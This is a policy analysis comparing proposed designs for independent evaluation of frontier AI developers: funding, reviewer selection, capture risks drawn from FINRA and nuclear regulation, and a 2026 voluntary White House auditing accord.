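Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants more direct government control through an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, with power to block a model's release from the first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Anthropic's June framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would also require each frontier developer to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. The Decoder reports that the evaluator could not have financial ties to the developer, and that a system of ratings and assignments would stop companies from seeking out a lenient one.

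Amodei went further in an essay on November 30, asking Congress to consider mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators embedded in the labs (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). An evaluator inside a lab could read test transcripts as they come in and ask the staff about them the same day. They could also see how the company uses a model before release, which UK AISI usually can't.

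The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations inspectors at American nuclear power plants and recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates. It normally moves inspectors to another plant after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the people there. AI evaluators would need a similar rule, probably with a much shorter limit, because constant contact seems to have done the most damage in the aducanumab case. They would also need an employer other than the lab, so that the lab couldn't fire them.

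### Comparing the designs

This table applies the same questions to each design. Some answers are inferences, because some proposals give less detail than others.

| | Auditor that the developer hires | Hassabis | Thomas | Federation of American Scientists | Anthropic's June framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the fee? | Developer and auditor | Left open | The organization, within limits in law | A federal scheme that developers join by choice | Developer and evaluator, presumably |
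| Can one payer threaten the budget? | Yes | Yes, while joining is voluntary | Hardly | Yes, if it can leave | Yes, for a small evaluator |
| Who picks the reviewer? | Developer | The standards body | The organization | The clearinghouse | An assignment system |
| Does pay depend on the result or on speed? | A mild report may win repeat business | Not on the result, but reviews last up to 30 days | No | Not if the clearinghouse pays a fixed fee | Less than under free choice |
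| Who can dismiss the reviewers? | Developer | The board, presumably | The board | The clearinghouse, by withdrawing accreditation | Whoever runs the ratings |

The Bessent plan has the same form as Hassabis's and leaves at least as much undecided. The FDA's drug fees would do well on most of these points, except for the negotiated deadlines and the need for Congress to renew the fees every five years.

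### Five payers are not three thousand

Designs that use industry money have to draw it from very few companies. Suppose a reviewing body costs $100 million a year and five developers split the bill equally. If the scheme is voluntary and one company leaves, the body loses $20 million, a fifth of its income. Thomas puts the pay of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, so the loss would equal the pay of about 20 engineers.

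Many more companies share drug fees. Even a large drug company might owe only about 2 percent of the total, a tenth of each AI developer's share. It also could not withhold the money.

Splitting the bill by revenue makes the concentration worse. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each payer's share and adding up the results. Dividing 1 by that sum gives the number of equal payers that would be just as concentrated. For five equal payers, the sum is 5 × 0.2², or 0.2, and dividing 1 by it gives 5. In the earlier New York example, where the five companies' shares were 50, 30, 15, 4 and 1 percent, the sum is about 0.36, so they are as concentrated as about 2.8 equal payers.

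If the fee is compulsory and its total is fixed, a company can't cut the reviewers' budget by leaving the American market. If one of the five leaves, the other four pay $25 million each and the reviewers keep their jobs. But a handful of companies can still agree to lobby for a smaller total, which would be much harder for hundreds of drug companies that compete in different diseases.

Thomas's levy on computing power would spread the cost over all buyers of computing power, including banks and hospitals that use AI, and reduce the developers' influence. But only a few companies would collect the levy. Google is both a leading developer and a major seller of computing power, so it would have two reasons to want a small budget. The legal minimum for the budget matters more here than the number of payers, because it limits how far any of them could push the budget down.

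### FINRA's record

More than 3,000 member firms pay for FINRA, far more than would pay for an AI body, but its history shows what can go wrong when an industry pays for its own regulator.

The clearest case of capture involves its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers. In 1994 two finance professors, William Christie and Paul Schultz, noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market almost never used odd eighths of a dollar in their quotes for many heavily traded stocks. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide, at investors' expense. The SEC reported in 1996 that dealers had undue influence over the association, which had failed to police them properly. The association agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better supervision and reorganized to give the public a larger voice.

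Christie and Schultz could find the pattern because stock quotes were available to researchers. If an AI regulator went easy on its members, the evidence would mostly be in confidential files.

FINRA has also missed serious fraud. A special committee of its board reported in 2009 that at least five sources had given credible warnings about the financier Allen Stanford between 2003 and 2005, years before the authorities shut down his $7 billion scheme. But reviewers who lack skill or persistence can miss fraud whether or not industry funds them. The SEC, whose budget Congress sets, failed in much the same way with Bernard Madoff. Its inspector general found that it had repeatedly sent inexperienced staff who did not follow up on obvious leads.

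FINRA's board now has 12 public members and 10 from industry. The public majority gives some protection, though Nguyen and colleagues report concerns about "composition drift", in which public members gradually acquire conflicts of interest. Nguyen and colleagues propose keeping industry money out of writing safety standards. Companies would instead pay for shared testing tools, and institutions with a public mission, such as the research organization RAND, would run the evaluations. Each company would have to commit both money and access for several years, so that it could not quietly withdraw either.

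In *Financial Crises Teach Us*, Graham Steele (2026) argues from the history of financial regulation that bodies like FINRA can do a narrow job but cannot replace public oversight. FINRA's record fits this view, since the reforms of 1996 came only after a government agency investigated.

### Pay and political control

Supporters of a private regulator have two main answers to the charge of capture. One is that governments don't pay enough. Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give an agency everything a self-regulatory organization has, including industry fees and high salaries, but says that in practice it does not let civil servants earn $1 million. The top salary advertised by the US testing center is $195,200, about a fifth of that.

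In 2016, Congress let the FDA pay some scientists and other specialists as much as the president's $400,000 salary, though that still doesn't match what AI companies pay. UK AISI has also recruited experts who took large pay cuts. A private body could hire more of these experts and probably keep them longer. It would still have to worry about those who plan to return to a developer, since stock in a successful AI company can be worth far more than $1 million a year.

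The other answer is that government agencies have lost some of their independence. Several American agencies, including the SEC, were meant to be independent of the White House because the president could not remove their leaders without good cause. In March 2025 President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, without citing good cause, and the Supreme Court sided with him in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Thomas concludes that any agency that supervises AI will now be open to political control, so independence has to come from a private board that the president can't dismiss.

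The White House removed a director of the US testing center after four days, which strengthens this argument. But a president who controlled the supervising agency could still interfere with a private board. In Thomas's design, that agency approves the budget and the rules and can veto new board members, so the president could hold the budget at the legal minimum and reject one candidate after another.

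The body that oversees the auditors of American public companies shows how exposed such an arrangement can be to political change. It is a private nonprofit funded mostly by the companies whose accounts the auditors check, not by the audit firms it inspects. But the SEC appoints its members, and removed its chairman in 2021 after a change of president. The next chair left in 2025 at the request of the SEC's new head. Thomas's rule that only the board can remove its members would prevent this if the courts accept it.

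The Federation of American Scientists also worries about *Slaughter* but draws a different lesson from it. Garcia and Siegel Singh would leave the technical judgments to private auditors and have Congress ensure that a federal body can still oversee those auditors.

### Who writes the entry rules

Critics also fear that large developers will use a regulator to keep out competitors. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture" and argued that big labs can absorb fixed costs that smaller companies can't. His point about costs holds if every company pays the same amount. A $20 million share would be 0.04 percent of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion a year and 20 percent for one that earns $100 million.

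A threshold can solve this by exempting small companies, so it matters who sets it. Hassabis would exempt models that are not at the frontier but would let the standards body choose the benchmarks that define the frontier. Board members from existing developers would therefore help decide which newcomers have to join. Thomas's proposal seems better. It gives the decision to the government supervisor because incumbents have an interest in setting the threshold to suit themselves.

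Exemptions also carry risks. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about smaller models, especially those anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. Hassabis's benchmarks would cover a small model if it were capable enough, but a threshold based on computing power might not.

The companies' own proposals give some idea of their priorities. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed the framework that OpenAI published in June and found that it described how state laws would be overridden in much more detail than the model-assessment institutions, most of which do not yet exist.

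### What the White House adopted

None of these designs had become law by early December 2026. The administration circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organization for AI, but the draft stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The body Hassabis proposed will almost certainly miss his end-of-year target. The plans from Thomas and the Federation of American Scientists remain proposals, and both would need legislation to work fully. Amodei's ideas met "a chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

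Trump instead signed a voluntary accord on September 29 with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI. Each company promised to set up internal controls and work with an "independent external auditor" to assess whether they were effective. A committee of the company's own board would read the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The text leaves open the possibility of making these steps law later.

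In this arrangement, shown in the first column of the table, the developer is free to choose, pay and replace its auditor. Even people who sell audits find it too loose. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, calls the lack of rules for auditors a giant loophole. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor similarly argues that credible rules would protect careful firms from being undercut by careless ones. Both would probably gain business from stricter rules, but they also know how this market works.

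*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that the White House published in December for the promises. Each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team and hire an auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for its technical controls by the end of January. The board committees should also aim to meet by the end of January. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, so a company could keep its promise by signing a contract on December 31.
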